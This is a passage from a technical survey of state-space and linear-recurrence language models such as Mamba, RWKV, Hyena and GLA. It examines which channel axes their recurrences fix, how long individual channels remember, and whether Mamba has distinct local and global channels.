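(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) / 2

into the other. After 5 steps it keeps 0.31 and leaks 0.28. After 20 steps both numbers are 0.06, and the memory no longer shows which of the new axes a signal entered on. The new axes don't have half-lives in the usual sense either, because a sum of two different exponentials does not shrink by a constant factor.

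If both decays were 0.9, nothing would leak. With decays of 0.90 and 0.91, each rotated axis would keep 0.61 after 5 steps and leak only 0.017. The algebraic condition either holds or fails, but its practical effect depends on how different the operators are, so two channels with nearly equal decays are almost interchangeable in practice.

*LightMamba* (2025), a hardware design for running Mamba, met the same obstacle in practice. The paper sought to rotate Mamba's memory to spread out extreme values, but found this impossible because the scan multiplies each coordinate separately.

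### Which axes each design fixes

In Mamba, the operator of an inner channel depends on its row of the table A, its step size and its skip weight. Two channels have the same operator only if all of these match on every text. Even before training, when the rows of A are identical, channels have different step sizes because their offsets b differ. The scan therefore fixes all the inner axes. The write and read vectors B and C don't affect this, because all channels share them and the full matrices that compute them from the inner vector could absorb a rotation of that vector.

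Hyena's filters fix its inner axes, because two channels could mix only if their filters were equal at every distance. Its layer has no activation function between the input and output matrices, so each channel's sign and scale remain free. For example, multiplying a value channel by −2 and dividing the matching column of the output matrix by −2 leaves the output unchanged. Mamba applies SiLU to each channel before the scan, and SiLU(−2a) is not −2 · SiLU(a), so only the order of the scan's input channels is arbitrary. RWKV-4 also fixes its inner axes, because each channel has its own decay, bonus and key.

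Gated linear attention (GLA) treats its two kinds of channel differently. Each key channel has its own decay, so the recurrence fixes the key axes. Every value channel in the head, however, passes through the same operator. The weight of token s in the output at token t is

T(t,s) = Σᵢ qₜ[i] · kₛ[i] · αₛ₊₁[i] ⋯ αₜ[i]

with no index for the value channel. As far as the recurrence is concerned, one can rotate the value channels of a head in any way and reverse the rotation in the output matrix. The same holds for RWKV-5 and RWKV-6.

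An ordinary attention head has even more freedom. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and its key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged, although some position encodings restrict this. Key coordinates in a Transformer are therefore largely arbitrary, and GLA's separate decays remove that freedom.

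Mamba-2 restores the freedom to rotate channels within a head. All inner channels in a head decay at the same rate and use the same B and C, so their operators are identical. *LowRank-SSM* (2026), another hardware design, exploits this by computing the product of step size and B once for each state mode and reusing it across neighbouring channels. The scan separates channels into heads but doesn't favour any axis within a head. A variant of Mamba-2 with a separate skip weight for every channel would be an exception, because these weights alone would make the operators differ. The state modes can also be rotated, since rotating B and C together leaves the sum Σₙ Cₜ[n] · Bⱼ[n] unchanged.

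| Design | Axes the recurrence or filters fix | Axes they leave free |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Inner channels and state modes | None |
| Hyena | Inner channels | None |
| RWKV-4 | Inner channels | None |
| GLA, RWKV-5, RWKV-6 | Key channels | Value channels within a head |
| Mamba-2 | Only the division into heads | Inner channels within a head; state modes |
| Kimi Delta Attention, RWKV-7 | Key channels | Value channels within a head |

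The last row needs a separate argument, because in these two designs the key channels no longer have operators of their own.

### When no choice of axes separates the memory

RWKV-7's correction step makes every key channel depend on the others. This coupling may only be an effect of the chosen axes, in which case a change of basis would separate the memory into independent channels. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, establishes when this is possible. At each token, a model multiplies its memory by a transition matrix. One fixed set of axes makes the memory's coordinates evolve independently for every text exactly when every pair of transition matrices gives the same product in either order and each matrix is diagonalisable, meaning that in some set of axes it just multiplies each coordinate by its own number.

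Mamba, Mamba-2 and GLA meet both conditions because their transitions are lists of decays, which give the same product in any order. The older S4 usually meets them too, but not in the axes it stores. Its transition is a single learned matrix with off-diagonal entries, and its memory separates along that matrix's eigenvectors. Mamba-3, a 2026 successor to Mamba-2, rotates pairs of memory coordinates by angles that depend on the text. These rotations can be split into single coordinates only by using complex numbers, so in real coordinates the smallest independent unit is a pair.

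Models that use the delta rule generally fail the first condition. The simplest is DeltaNet, which corrects its memory but has no decay. Its transition matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where k is the key and β the strength of the correction. Rochau gives an example with two key channels, β = ½ and the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The transition matrices are

A = [0.5, 0; 0, 1]  and  A′ = [0.75, −0.25; −0.25, 0.75]

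with a semicolon between rows. Start with a memory of (1, 0) and add nothing new. Applying A and then A′ gives (0.375, −0.125). Applying A′ and then A gives (0.375, −0.25). The order of the tokens changes the result, which could not happen if the memory consisted of independently fading channels in any axes. Two such matrices commute only if the keys are parallel or perpendicular, or if one correction has zero strength.

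Setting every decay in RWKV-7 to about 0.74 and every correction strength to ½, both within the model's allowed ranges, produces the same conflict. Kimi Delta Attention contains Gated DeltaNet as a special case, and Rochau places that model outside the separable class too. These results hold for typical weights, but a model whose keys all pointed along one line, for example, would still separate.

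Whether some axes separate the memory and whether the recurrence singles out its own axes are different questions. Rotating the keys and queries of DeltaNet gives another DeltaNet with the same output, so its recurrence has no preferred axes, even though no axes separate its memory. Kimi Delta Attention adds a decay for each key channel. A rotation would turn this list of decays into a full matrix, which the architecture cannot represent, so the key axes are fixed. RWKV-7 has separate decays as well as separate correction strengths. All four combinations occur:

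| | Recurrence leaves the key or state axes free | Recurrence fixes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Some axes separate the memory** | Mamba-2 | Mamba, GLA, RWKV-5, RWKV-6 |
| **No axes separate it** | DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention, RWKV-7 |

A key channel in RWKV-7 is therefore a distinguished axis without being an independent memory.

The theorem requires the axes to be fixed. If they may change with the text, almost any recurrence can be rewritten without decay. For example, if one channel has hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and we define gₜ = hₜ / 0.9ᵗ, then gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + xₜ / 0.9ᵗ, which has no decay. The decay has moved into the write, which is scaled by a factor that grows at every token, and into the readout, which has to multiply g by 0.9ᵗ. Rochau proves the general version for all invertible transitions, including RWKV-7's when they are invertible, but writing and reading may then depend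 on the entire text so far. A channel's decay is therefore well defined only under a convention that keeps the axes fixed.

The theorem does not apply to Hyena, because a freely learned filter generally has no equivalent memory of fixed size and therefore no transition matrix to test. Hyena's fixed axes follow from the commutation argument alone.

### The scan is not the only cause

Mamba's short convolution, SiLU and gate act on each inner channel separately, as the scan does. No full matrix comes between these steps on the main path, so all four single out the same axes.

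The commutation argument also covers the short convolution and the gate. The convolution has separate weights for every channel, so it is an operator Tᵢ. The gate is one too, because it multiplies channel i at token t by that channel's own number. Two channels could mix only if their gates agreed at every token of every text. SiLU is not linear, but Singh's theorem on coordinate-wise functions rules out rotations there. Each of these three operations would fix Mamba's inner axes even without the scan.

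This matters most for the axes that a recurrence leaves free. In Mamba-2, the short convolution and SiLU act on the inner channels and on B and C, as Rochau notes, and a gate follows the scan. The whole block therefore fixes the inner channels and the state modes, although its scan fixes neither. The normalisation step before Mamba-2's output matrix does not help fix them, because it divides by a length, which rotations preserve, and the next matrix can absorb its learned scales.

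GLA and the later RWKV models multiply each value channel by an output gate, which fixes the value axes. RWKV-7 also ties these axes together across layers. According to Peng and colleagues, every layer after the first blends its value vector with the first layer's, using a separate blending weight for each channel. Value channel 20 in layer 10 receives part of value channel 20 from the first layer, so rotating the values in one layer would break that match.

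The architectural test gives the same result for Mamba with or without the scan, so measuring the scan's own contribution requires an experiment. It would compare two models that differ only in whether channels have separate decays, with no other operation in either model that favours the axes. No such experiment appears to have been published. Comparing Mamba with Mamba-2 would not isolate the scan's effect, because both models have convolutions, activation functions and gates that also favour the axes, and the models differ in other ways.

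Researchers have run such an experiment for activation functions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* used specially built functions whose preferred directions could point away from the coordinate axes, and the network's activations followed those directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, then compared networks with and without preferred directions. The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input. One version applied tanh to each coordinate. The other applied it to the length of the vector and kept the direction:

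f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x / ‖x‖

The two functions agree along the axes and differ only in directions between them. Bird removed other sources of preferred directions from the network, so any difference in the activations had to come from the activation function. Activations tended to collect in discrete clusters arranged around the axes with the coordinate-wise function, but stayed continuous with the other. Functions related to ReLU gave a similar contrast.

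An operation that treats axes unequally can therefore shape what a network learns. Separate decays might have a similar effect because they also treat axes unequally, but they are linear, and these autoencoders had no sequence to mix. A similar test for the scan could use one convolution filter for all channels, replace SiLU and the gates with functions that treat all directions equally, and train the model once with separate decays and once with a single decay. It would also have to avoid Adam, which favours the axes even without these operations.

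### The residual stream

Mamba's inner axes are fixed, but those of its residual stream are not, because full matrices map the stream to the inner vector and back. If we rotate the residual stream by R, the matrices that write to it become RWᵒ, and those that read from it become WᵖRᵀ and WᶻRᵀ. Mamba's normalisation divides by the length of the vector, which the rotation doesn't change, and the normalisation's learned scales can be merged into the reading matrices before the rotation. Every inner channel then receives the same numbers as before. *LightMamba* uses this freedom to merge rotations into the table that turns tokens into vectors and the final matrix that turns vectors into predictions.

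In a space without privileged axes, researchers have to find directions by other means. Elhage and colleagues give the example of taking the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" to get a gender direction.

RWKV is an exception, because its token shift acts on each coordinate of the normalised residual stream before any matrix does. Two channels with different blending weights μ have different operators, so they cannot be rotated together. In RWKV-7, each layer has six sets of these weights for sequence mixing and a seventh for the MLP. Two residual-stream channels could be rotated together only if they had the same weights in all seven sets, in every layer. RWKV's architecture therefore fixes the residual axes, while Mamba's and GLA's leave them free.

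Training can still make axes unusual when the architecture leaves them free. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the original residual axes of 12 language models with random rotations of them. Three of the models were Mambas, with 130, 370 and 790 million parameters. In the main test, the researchers gave two models the same 627 sentences, paired each channel of one with the most strongly correlated channel of the other, and measured each pair's correlation on held-out sentences. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one model's axes would make no difference to these correlations.

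With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Rotation also lowered the average correlation when the researchers matched channels to brain scans of people reading the sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Mamba showed a similar pattern to the Transformers.

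Transformers show this effect without separate channel operators, so it evidently doesn't require them. In five sizes of Pythia, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and 0.014 at the end, so most of it is learned, at least in Pythia. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead a residual-stream channel to draw most of its input from a few MLP units and so take on their response pattern. In Mamba, inner channels could play the role of those MLP units, and the scan would then influence the residual axes indirectly. Nobody has tested this. The 12 models also include no RWKV, whose architecture itself gives reason to expect a preference.

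### Why fixed axes need not carry meaning

The symmetry argument limits which changes of basis in the inner space leave the model unchanged. The input matrix can still map a concept to any direction in that space, including one that spans many channels.

Separate decays do make some of these directions less suitable for storing a concept. Suppose a model writes a concept equally to two channels with decays of 0.5 and 0.9, at 45 degrees to both axes. Five steps later, the fast channel retains 3% of its value and the slow one 59%, so the stored vector points almost entirely along the slow channel, about 87 degrees from the fast channel's axis. A later matrix tuned to the original direction would recover only 31% of the signal. Storing the concept in channels that decay at the same rate would work better because its direction would not change.

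But that is a reason to use a group of similar channels, not a single one. At the start of training, the step sizes in a Mamba layer are so close together that most channels have almost the same operator as some others. A concept spread over such a group keeps nearly the same direction as it fades. Superposition remains possible within the group, and a single channel can contribute to many concepts. If the scan encourages any alignment, this reasoning suggests it would sort information more by how long it has to last than by topic.

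The role of a fixed axis can also change from one text to the next. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Bhattacharya (2026) studied Mamba's state modes, whose contributions to a channel's output add up exactly because the modes do not interact. Bhattacharya kept 8 of the 16 modes in each channel and measured the error in the layer's output. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing the modes again for every 1,024 tokens gave roughly half the error of keeping one selection throughout. Each new choice used the same text on which the error was measured, so this is an upper limit on the possible gain. A mode's decay parameters are fixed, but its importance varied with the text, mostly because of the write vector B and hardly at all because of the step size.

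A fixed axis may also mean different things in two copies of a model. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* showed that the neurons of separately trained networks matched poorly. This is why de Varda and colleagues distinguish between an axis that recurs across models and one that lines up with an interpretable property.

They tested the second idea on residual-stream channels, using properties such as grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant a word is. The original axes again beat random rotations, by 0.02 to 0.05 in average correlation. Linear predictors of these properties also concentrated their weight on fewer channels in the original axes. But when the researchers trained a rotation to match the properties as closely as possible, the resulting perpendicular axes did much better than the original ones in all 12 models. A single rotation fitted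 to 16 tasks at once did about as well as a separate one for each task.

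## How long do individual channels remember?

A decay of 0.9 halves old content in about 7 tokens, and a decay of 0.99 in 69. Memory length is easiest to read off in RWKV-4, because each inner channel has one decay that stays the same for every text. In the other designs, published measurements are more often of layers, heads or filters than of single channels.

### RWKV-4: decays that rise with depth

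Peng and colleagues plotted the trained decays of the 12-layer RWKV-169M. Many decays in the first layer are close to 0, and several in the last layers are very close or equal to 1. A channel with a decay of 0 averages only the current token and the one before it. A channel with a decay of 1 keeps every earlier token at full weight, although each new token reduces their share of the average. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fast channels in the first layer help with tasks such as parsing the text, but the plot alone cannot show this.

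They also caution that the pattern is only partly learned, because some of it comes from the starting values. Channel i of d in layer l of L, both counted from 0, starts with the number

θ[i] = −5 + 8 · (i/(d − 1))^(0.7 + 1.3·l/(L − 1))

The model turns this number into a decay of exp(−exp(θ)) (Balasubramanian, 2026, *All Routes Lead to Collapse*). The exponent used at initialization grows from 0.7 in the first layer to 2 in the last, so later layers start training with more slow channels.

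| Position of the channel in its layer | Starting half-life, first layer | Starting half-life, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First (slowest) | 103 tokens | 103 tokens |
| A quarter of the way | 5 tokens | 62 tokens |
| Halfway | 0.7 tokens | 14 tokens |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.15 tokens | 1.1 tokens |
| Last (fastest) | 0.03 tokens | 0.03 tokens |

By this formula, 22% of the channels in the first layer and 59% of those in the last start with a decay above 0.9, so the rise with depth existed before training. Training probably lengthened some memories, because no channel starts with a decay above 0.993 and a decay of exactly 1 would have to be learned. The plot sorts the channels within each layer, so it can't show how much any particular channel's decay changed.

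A second experiment gives some independent support for long memory in late layers. Peng and colleagues traced how the 24-layer RWKV-430M recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They added noise to the vectors of the words naming the tower, restored the original activations of one layer at one token, and measured how likely the model was to answer "Paris". The fact first appeared in layer 4, just after "The Eiffel". Mostly layer 20 then carried it through the text until the model used it to answer. The experiment covered only one prompt, and because it restored whole layers, it doesn't identify which channels held the fact.

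### Mamba, GLA and HGRN2: typical decays after training

A Mamba channel has no single decay rate, because its step size changes with every token. At initialization, the step sizes give each channel's slowest state mode a half-life between 7 and 693 tokens. There is less evidence about trained values, and most of it comes from related models rather than Mamba itself.

Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, compared several decay formulas in otherwise identical models. In their main comparison, every key channel had its own decay, even with Mamba-2's formula, which normally produces one decay per head. They trained the models on about 10 billion tokens, ran them on 2,048-token stretches of Shakespeare, and took the median decay in each layer. The medians below come from models with 160 million parameters, and the losses (prediction errors)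 come from models with 1.45 billion.

| Decay formula | Layer medians | Half-life at that decay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | Around 0.8, always above 0.6 | 3 tokens at 0.8 | 2.513 |
| HGRN2 | Near 0.2 in some layers | 0.4 tokens at 0.2 | 2.526 |
| GLA | Near 0.2 in some layers | 0.4 tokens at 0.2 | 2.530 |
| LightNet | Almost 1 | 23 tokens at 0.97, the overall average | 2.561 |

A median half-life of 3 tokens looks very short compared with Mamba's starting range, but it describes only a typical channel at a typical token. A minority of slow channels could hold content for hundreds of tokens without affecting the median. Medians also don't show whether channels form distinct local and global groups.

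HGRN2, a recurrent network closely related to GLA, puts a floor under its decays:

λₜ = floor + (1 − floor) · σ(fₜ)

Here fₜ is a number computed from the text. With a floor of 0.9, for example, content has a half-life of at least 6.6 tokens, whatever the text. HGRN2 also uses 1 − λₜ as the key, so a channel that forgets slowly writes little at each step. GLA has no floor, and its medians in later layers were much smaller than HGRN2's, so training alone doesn't seem to give later layers a long memory in every design. This is another reason to attribute part of RWKV-4's pattern to its starting values.

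Some designers build the rise with depth into the model. TNL, a linear attention model with one fixed decay per head, uses a formula that moves every head's decay closer to 1 in later layers. When Qin and colleagues started from the same values but let the model learn its decays, training shortened the memory by lowering the median decays from almost 1 to around 0.8, and the loss dropped from 2.552 to 2.545.

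Qin and colleagues also tested how long the starting values persist. They used the simple formula λₜ = σ(fₜ + b) and chose the offset b so that the decay started at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. In most layers, the median decay ended below its starting value, but models that started higher also ended higher. The loss barely differed, at 2.516 with a start of 0.8 and 2.511 with 0.95. A trained model's decays can still reflect the starting value its designers chose after 10 billion tokens, and quite different decays can work almost equally well.

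This complicates their advice that medians of around 0.8 work best. The advice rests largely on comparing formulas that also differ in other ways, and the best starting value in their test was 0.99. Very fast decay appears to hurt performance. When they removed the learned offset from Mamba-2's formula, nearly all medians fell below 0.4 and the loss rose from 2.513 to 2.585. Without the offset, an input of zero gives a decay of 0.5 raised to the power |A|, which is below 0.5 when |A| is above 1.

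### Hyena: long filters that need few modes

Hyena has filters instead of decays. Poli and colleagues propose a rough measure of memory, which counts the past positions whose input can still change the current output. For a single convolution, this is the number of non-zero filter weights. The count isn't very useful for Hyena, because the constant in its window would give nearly every channel a memory as long as the text. The window's rate, which differs between channels, isn't a reliable guide either, because the network that generates the filters can reshape them during training.

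Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2023), in *Laughing Hyena Distillery*, examined what the filters look like afterwards. They found that trained filters typically decay to zero within a finite distance. They then replaced each filter with a small recurrent memory, which makes generating text cheaper. The replacement is a sum of m modes:

f̂[s] = Σₙ Rₙ · λₙ^(s − 1)

for distances s of at least 1, with m terms in the sum. Each λₙ is a complex number. Its size sets how fast the mode fades, its angle makes the mode oscillate, and Rₙ sets how much the mode contributes.

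A classical theorem gives the number of modes a filter needs. Arrange its weights in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is f[i + j]. The rank of this matrix, which is the number of independent rows, equals the smallest number of modes that reproduce the filter exactly. For the filter f[s] = 0.9ˢ, the matrix begins

[0.81, 0.729; 0.729, 0.656]

The second row is 0.9 times the first, so the rank is 1 and a single mode is enough. A real filter's matrix rarely has an exactly low rank. Its singular values measure how much each independent component contributes, so they show how much accuracy is lost by keeping only a few modes.

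Hyena's filters need many modes at the start of training and fewer as training proceeds. Massaroli and colleagues found that fewer than 32 modes suffice for trained Hyena models and fewer than 8 for H3, an earlier convolutional model. They tested how limiting the number of modes affects language tasks, using a 154-million-parameter variant of Hyena in which groups of channels share a filter. With 16 modes per filter, the model predicted the last word of a passage with 43.1% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the original, but with 8 modes its accuracy fell to zero.

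Although a Hyena filter can in principle take almost any shape, the trained ones behave much like a small set of fading memories, or modes. This makes them more like Mamba's channels, which also have 16 state modes in the small model, than the two designs suggest. The match is loose because Hyena's modes, unlike Mamba's, can oscillate, and Mamba's decay rates change with the text.

The number of modes measures how complex a filter's shape is, regardless of its length. A single mode with λ = 0.999 has a half-life of 693 tokens, while a filter only 20 tokens long may need many modes if its weights are irregular.

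### Spreading timescales evenly on a logarithmic scale

If starting values persist, it matters how designers choose them. A channel with decay rate p retains a fraction exp(−ps) of its content after s tokens, and its timescale is 1/p, about 1.44 half-lives. Cao (2026) argues in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* that a model's channels should have timescales evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is a fixed multiple of the one before.

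The argument starts from redundancy. Two channels with nearly the same rate respond to the past in nearly the same way, so the second adds little. Cao measures the overlap of their responses as

overlap = 2√(p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

which equals 1 for identical rates. Rates of 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.94, and so do rates of 0.001 and 0.002, because only the ratio matters. Rates of 15 and 16 have an overlap of 0.9995. Evenly spaced rates therefore waste units at the fast end. The 16 modes of a Mamba channel start out this way, with rates proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on, so eight of them lie between 9 and 16, within a single doubling.

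Cao also assumes that, in text, the statistical dependence between tokens falls off as a power of the distance between them, and that each doubling of the context adds roughly the same amount of useful information. Earlier measurements of language approximately support both assumptions. If they hold, each doubling should get the same number of channels, with as many timescales between 1 and 2 tokens as between 1,024 and 2,048.

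For N channels and a text of T tokens, Cao derives an approximation error that shrinks like exp(−cN/log T) when each timescale is a fixed multiple of the one before. With evenly spaced decay rates, the error shrinks like exp(−cN/√T), so long texts require many more channels. The derivation is hard to check because the paper uses the same symbol for a decay rate and its logarithm, but the algorithm clearly shows which of the two is evenly spaced.

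Cao's method, called PoST, makes two changes. In Mamba-2, where each head has one A, it replaces the independently learned values with a running sum:

pₖ = pₖ₋₁ + softplus(δₖ₋₁),  Aₖ = −exp(pₖ)

Here p is the logarithm of the rate. Softplus is always positive, so the heads stay in order from slowest to fastest throughout training. The gaps start out equal, but the model can learn to change them.

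The second change stretches the timescales as the text grows. At token 45, a head with a timescale of 2,000 tokens has no tokens that far back to retain. Cao calculates that with timescales spread evenly from 1 to 2,048 tokens, only about half the channels are useful at that point. PoST therefore divides the exponent of each decay by t^α, where t is the token's position and α falls from 1 for the slowest head to 0 for the fastest. At token 100, the slowest head's timescale is 100 times its base value, a middle head's is 10 times, and the fastest head's is unchanged. Even with a constant step size, these heads no longer have a fixed half-life.

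RWKV-7 computes a decay for each key channel with a sigmoid. PoST sorts and spaces the fixed numbers inside the sigmoid and subtracts α · ln t from them. This stretches the timescales of the slow channels in nearly the same way and has less effect on the fast ones. At the start of training, the fastest channel has a timescale of about 2.65 tokens. By the paper's formulas, the slowest has a timescale of 2,048 · t tokens before the text-dependent part is added. That exceeds 4 million tokens by the end of the 2,048-token training window, so in practice this channel hardly forgets at all. The paper gives 2,048 tokens for the end of the window, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.

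Cao trained models with and without PoST on the same data, then tested how well they retrieved "needle" sentences hidden in a longer text. Cao also measured their average score on seven standard benchmarks.

| Model | Needle retrieval, average | Standard benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180M parameters | 6.3% → 18.8% | 38.7% → 38.8% |
| Mamba-2, 440M parameters | 24.4% → 28.0% | 42.2% → 42.5% |
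| RWKV-7, 180M parameters | 25.5% → 25.1% | 39.8% → 40.6% |

Mamba-2 became much better at retrieval, especially at the smaller size, but RWKV-7 did not. Both improved on a synthetic test in which small two-layer models had to look up values from a list of key–value pairs. With the largest memory and texts eight times as long as in training, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 52.9% for RWKV-7 and from 18.9% to 25.1% for Mamba-2. These comparisons test both changes together, so they don't separate the effect of even spacing from that of stretching.

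Cao attributes the difference between the two designs to their ordinary timescales. In standard Mamba-2, most heads ended up with similar values of A, and Cao concludes that they all forget quickly. But these timescales leave out the step size, so two heads with the same A can forget at very different speeds. The plots show that the learned values of A are redundant, but they don't establish that the heads' memories are redundant.

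### What happens when the decays change

The studies so far mostly measure decays or choose new ones before training. Balasubramanian changed the decays in trained models to see how they affect concentration, the tendency of a few tokens to receive much of a layer's total weight.

The measure uses the attention-like matrices described earlier. A source token's share is its total weight, which is the sum of its column, divided by the sum of all columns. With 128 tokens, an even split would give each source a share of 0.008. Balasubramanian defines the onset of concentration as the first layer in which the largest share averages more than 0.20.

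In the trained RWKV-4 model with 169 million parameters, the largest share peaks at about 0.28. The text of the paper puts the onset at 50% of the model's depth and a table puts it at 42%, a difference of one layer out of 12. Balasubramanian then changed the decay of every channel and reran the whole model:

- With decay so fast that only the latest token survived, the largest share stayed at 0.015 in every layer, so concentration never began.
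- With no decay at all, the onset moved forward to 17% of the depth, while the peak rose only to 0.288.

The first result follows almost entirely from the definition of concentration, though the paper treats it as proof that carrying information forward causes concentration. When the decay is 0, each token can influence only its own output and the next one. Even if a token received all the weight in both, its share would be 2 out of 128, or 0.016, so the model could not have concentrated under this measure, whatever it had learned.

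The second result is more informative. Removing decay automatically favours early tokens, because more outputs can draw on them. But with equal keys and no bonus for the current token, the first token's share would be only about 0.04. A share above 0.20 requires some tokens to have much larger keys than others. Balasubramanian expected longer memory to delay concentration, but found the opposite.

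As decay gets faster, a token's weight in late outputs depends less on its content and more on its position. Without decay, this weight correlated with the size of the token's key (0.36) and hardly with its position (−0.09). With the learned decays, the two correlations were similar, at 0.17 and 0.20. With faster decay, position mattered more than key size, and its correlation rose towards 0.43.

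Balasubramanian froze Mamba's step sizes at an average, so that they no longer responded to individual tokens. Across four models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest share had peaked at 0.23 to 0.31 before this change. Freezing the step sizes lowered these peaks by 0.17 to 0.28, leaving almost no concentration. Freezing the write and read vectors B and C as well made the weights nearly uniform. The step size controls writing as well as forgetting, so this experiment does not show that memory length alone caused the effect.

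Balasubramanian is a single independent researcher, and the Mamba and RWKV measurements use 16 texts of 128 tokens each. Each text is only slightly longer than the longest starting half-life in RWKV-4, so the experiments provide little evidence about memory over thousands of tokens. They also change all channels at once, so they don't show whether a few slow channels cause the concentration.

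## Does Mamba have distinct local and global channels?

Mamba's inner channels differ widely in how long they keep content. Several papers sort them into local channels, which respond only to nearby tokens, and global channels, which reach back over the whole text. There is much better evidence that the channels differ than that they fall into two kinds. Interventions show that slow channels, which keep content longer, help a model recall earlier tokens, but none of these papers shows a gap between a slow group and a fast group.

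### LongMamba's two classes

The division into local and global channels comes from *LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of why Mamba fails on texts much longer than its training texts. The researchers ran Mamba-130M on a text of 2,000 tokens, its training length, and plotted the attention-like matrices of five inner channels in layer 12. On each plot they outlined the region where weights exceed 0.001. In three channels this region covered only a short stretch before each token, and they call such channels local. In the other two, which they call global, it covered the whole text.

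On a text of 16,000 tokens, the two global channels no longer reached back to the beginning. Old content keeps fading as the step sizes add up. If a state mode retains a tenth of the first token's content after 2,000 tokens and its step sizes stay similar, it retains only 0.1⁸, or one part in 100 million, after 16,000.

LongMamba tries to prevent this loss without retraining the model. It calculates the fraction that each state mode retains over the training length and averages it over the modes of a channel. If the average exceeds a threshold θ, the channel counts as global. In global channels only, the method then skips every token whose step size is below a cut-off g:

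hₜ = hₜ₋₁  if Δₜ < g

When a token is skipped, the channel's old memory doesn't fade and nothing is added to it. The cut-off for skipping depends on the channel and the length of the text. Ye and colleagues set it using five sample texts, so that a channel retains about as much at the end of a long text as at the end of a training-length one.

For a text eight times the training length, the step sizes of the tokens that the filter keeps must therefore add up to an eighth of the original total. The filter keeps the tokens with the largest step sizes, so it can keep at most an eighth of the tokens. In a 16,000-token text, a global channel updates its memory for at most about 2,000 tokens, while the local channels process all 16,000.

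### Filtering channels or filtering layers

An earlier method, *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024), also filters tokens by step size, but it works on whole layers. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured how far back each layer reaches by averaging the distances between tokens, weighted by the attention-like matrices. In Mamba-130M, layers 16 and 17 reached furthest. DeciMamba picks the layers with the longest reach, scores each token by its step size averaged over all channels, and removes the lowest-scoring tokens. When Mamba-130M was fine-tuned to find a five-digit code in texts of 2,000 tokens, it could find the code in texts of up to 128,000 tokens with DeciMamba, compared with 16,000 for ordinary Mamba.

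Ye and colleagues compared the methods on LongBench-E, a set of 13 tasks with long inputs, including question answering, summarisation and code completion. They also tested Mamba-2 and Zamba2, a hybrid of state space and attention layers. DeciMamba's code supports only the original Mamba.

| Model | Unmodified | DeciMamba | LongMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 8.37% | 13.38% | 17.33% |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 8.21% | – | 17.34% |
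| Zamba2-1.2B | 11.43% | – | 17.82% |

Four of the 13 tasks account for about 90% of Mamba-1.4B's gain: two code completion tasks, a trivia task and a question classification task. The score on one code completion task rose from 16.39% to 46.29%, while accuracy on two other tasks fell slightly. Code completion may depend heavily on recent lines, so part of the improvement could come from keeping the model stable on long inputs rather than from better recall of distant text.

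LongMamba also improved results on tests that were not used to tune it. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval and reasoning tasks, it raised Zamba2's average accuracy from 7.00% to 31.58% with 16,000 tokens and from 2.72% to 13.83% with 32,000. On one 32,000-token task, finding a passkey hidden in a collection of essays, accuracy rose from 0% to 73%. LongMamba kept perplexity, a measure of prediction error, below 20 on books of up to 60,000 tokens, while the unmodified models' perplexity exceeded 40 after about 10,000.

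These experiments show that the filter helps. Ye and colleagues suggest that it beats DeciMamba because it leaves the local channels unchanged, but the two methods also differ in which layers they change, how many tokens they remove, and whether each channel has its own cut-off. A better test of that explanation would apply the same filter to an equal number of random channels, or to local channels only. Ye and colleagues report neither comparison.

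### One label, three memory lengths

The classification depends on θ. Ye and colleagues tried 11 values for each model, from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 0.5, and kept the one with the highest average on LongBench-E, the same benchmark as in the table above. The chosen values differ enormously. If a channel forgets at a constant rate and retains exactly θ after L tokens, its half-life is

t½ = L · ln 2 / ln(1/θ)

| Model | Training length L | Chosen θ | Half-life at the threshold |
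|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,000 tokens | 10⁻³⁰ | About 20 tokens |
| Mamba2-1.3B | 2,000 tokens | 0.05 | About 460 tokens |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 4,000 tokens | 10⁻⁵ | About 240 tokens |

A "global" channel in Mamba-1.4B can therefore have a half-life of 20 tokens, which leaves about 3% of a token's content after 100 tokens. Such a channel doesn't fit the original description of a global channel, whose reach is comparable to the whole training text. Its half-life is also near the bottom of the starting range for the slowest state modes, 7 to 693 tokens. Averaging over modes hardly changes the threshold for Mamba-1.4B. If only one of the 16 modes retains content, its half-life at the threshold is 21 tokens instead of 20.

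The assumption of constant forgetting matters more. Suppose a channel holds its content almost perfectly, except at six points in 2,000 tokens where it clears all but one part in 100,000. Over the whole text it retains the same 10⁻³⁰ as a channel that fades steadily, yet it can hold content for about 300 tokens at a time. A single number for the whole text therefore does not distinguish the two channels.

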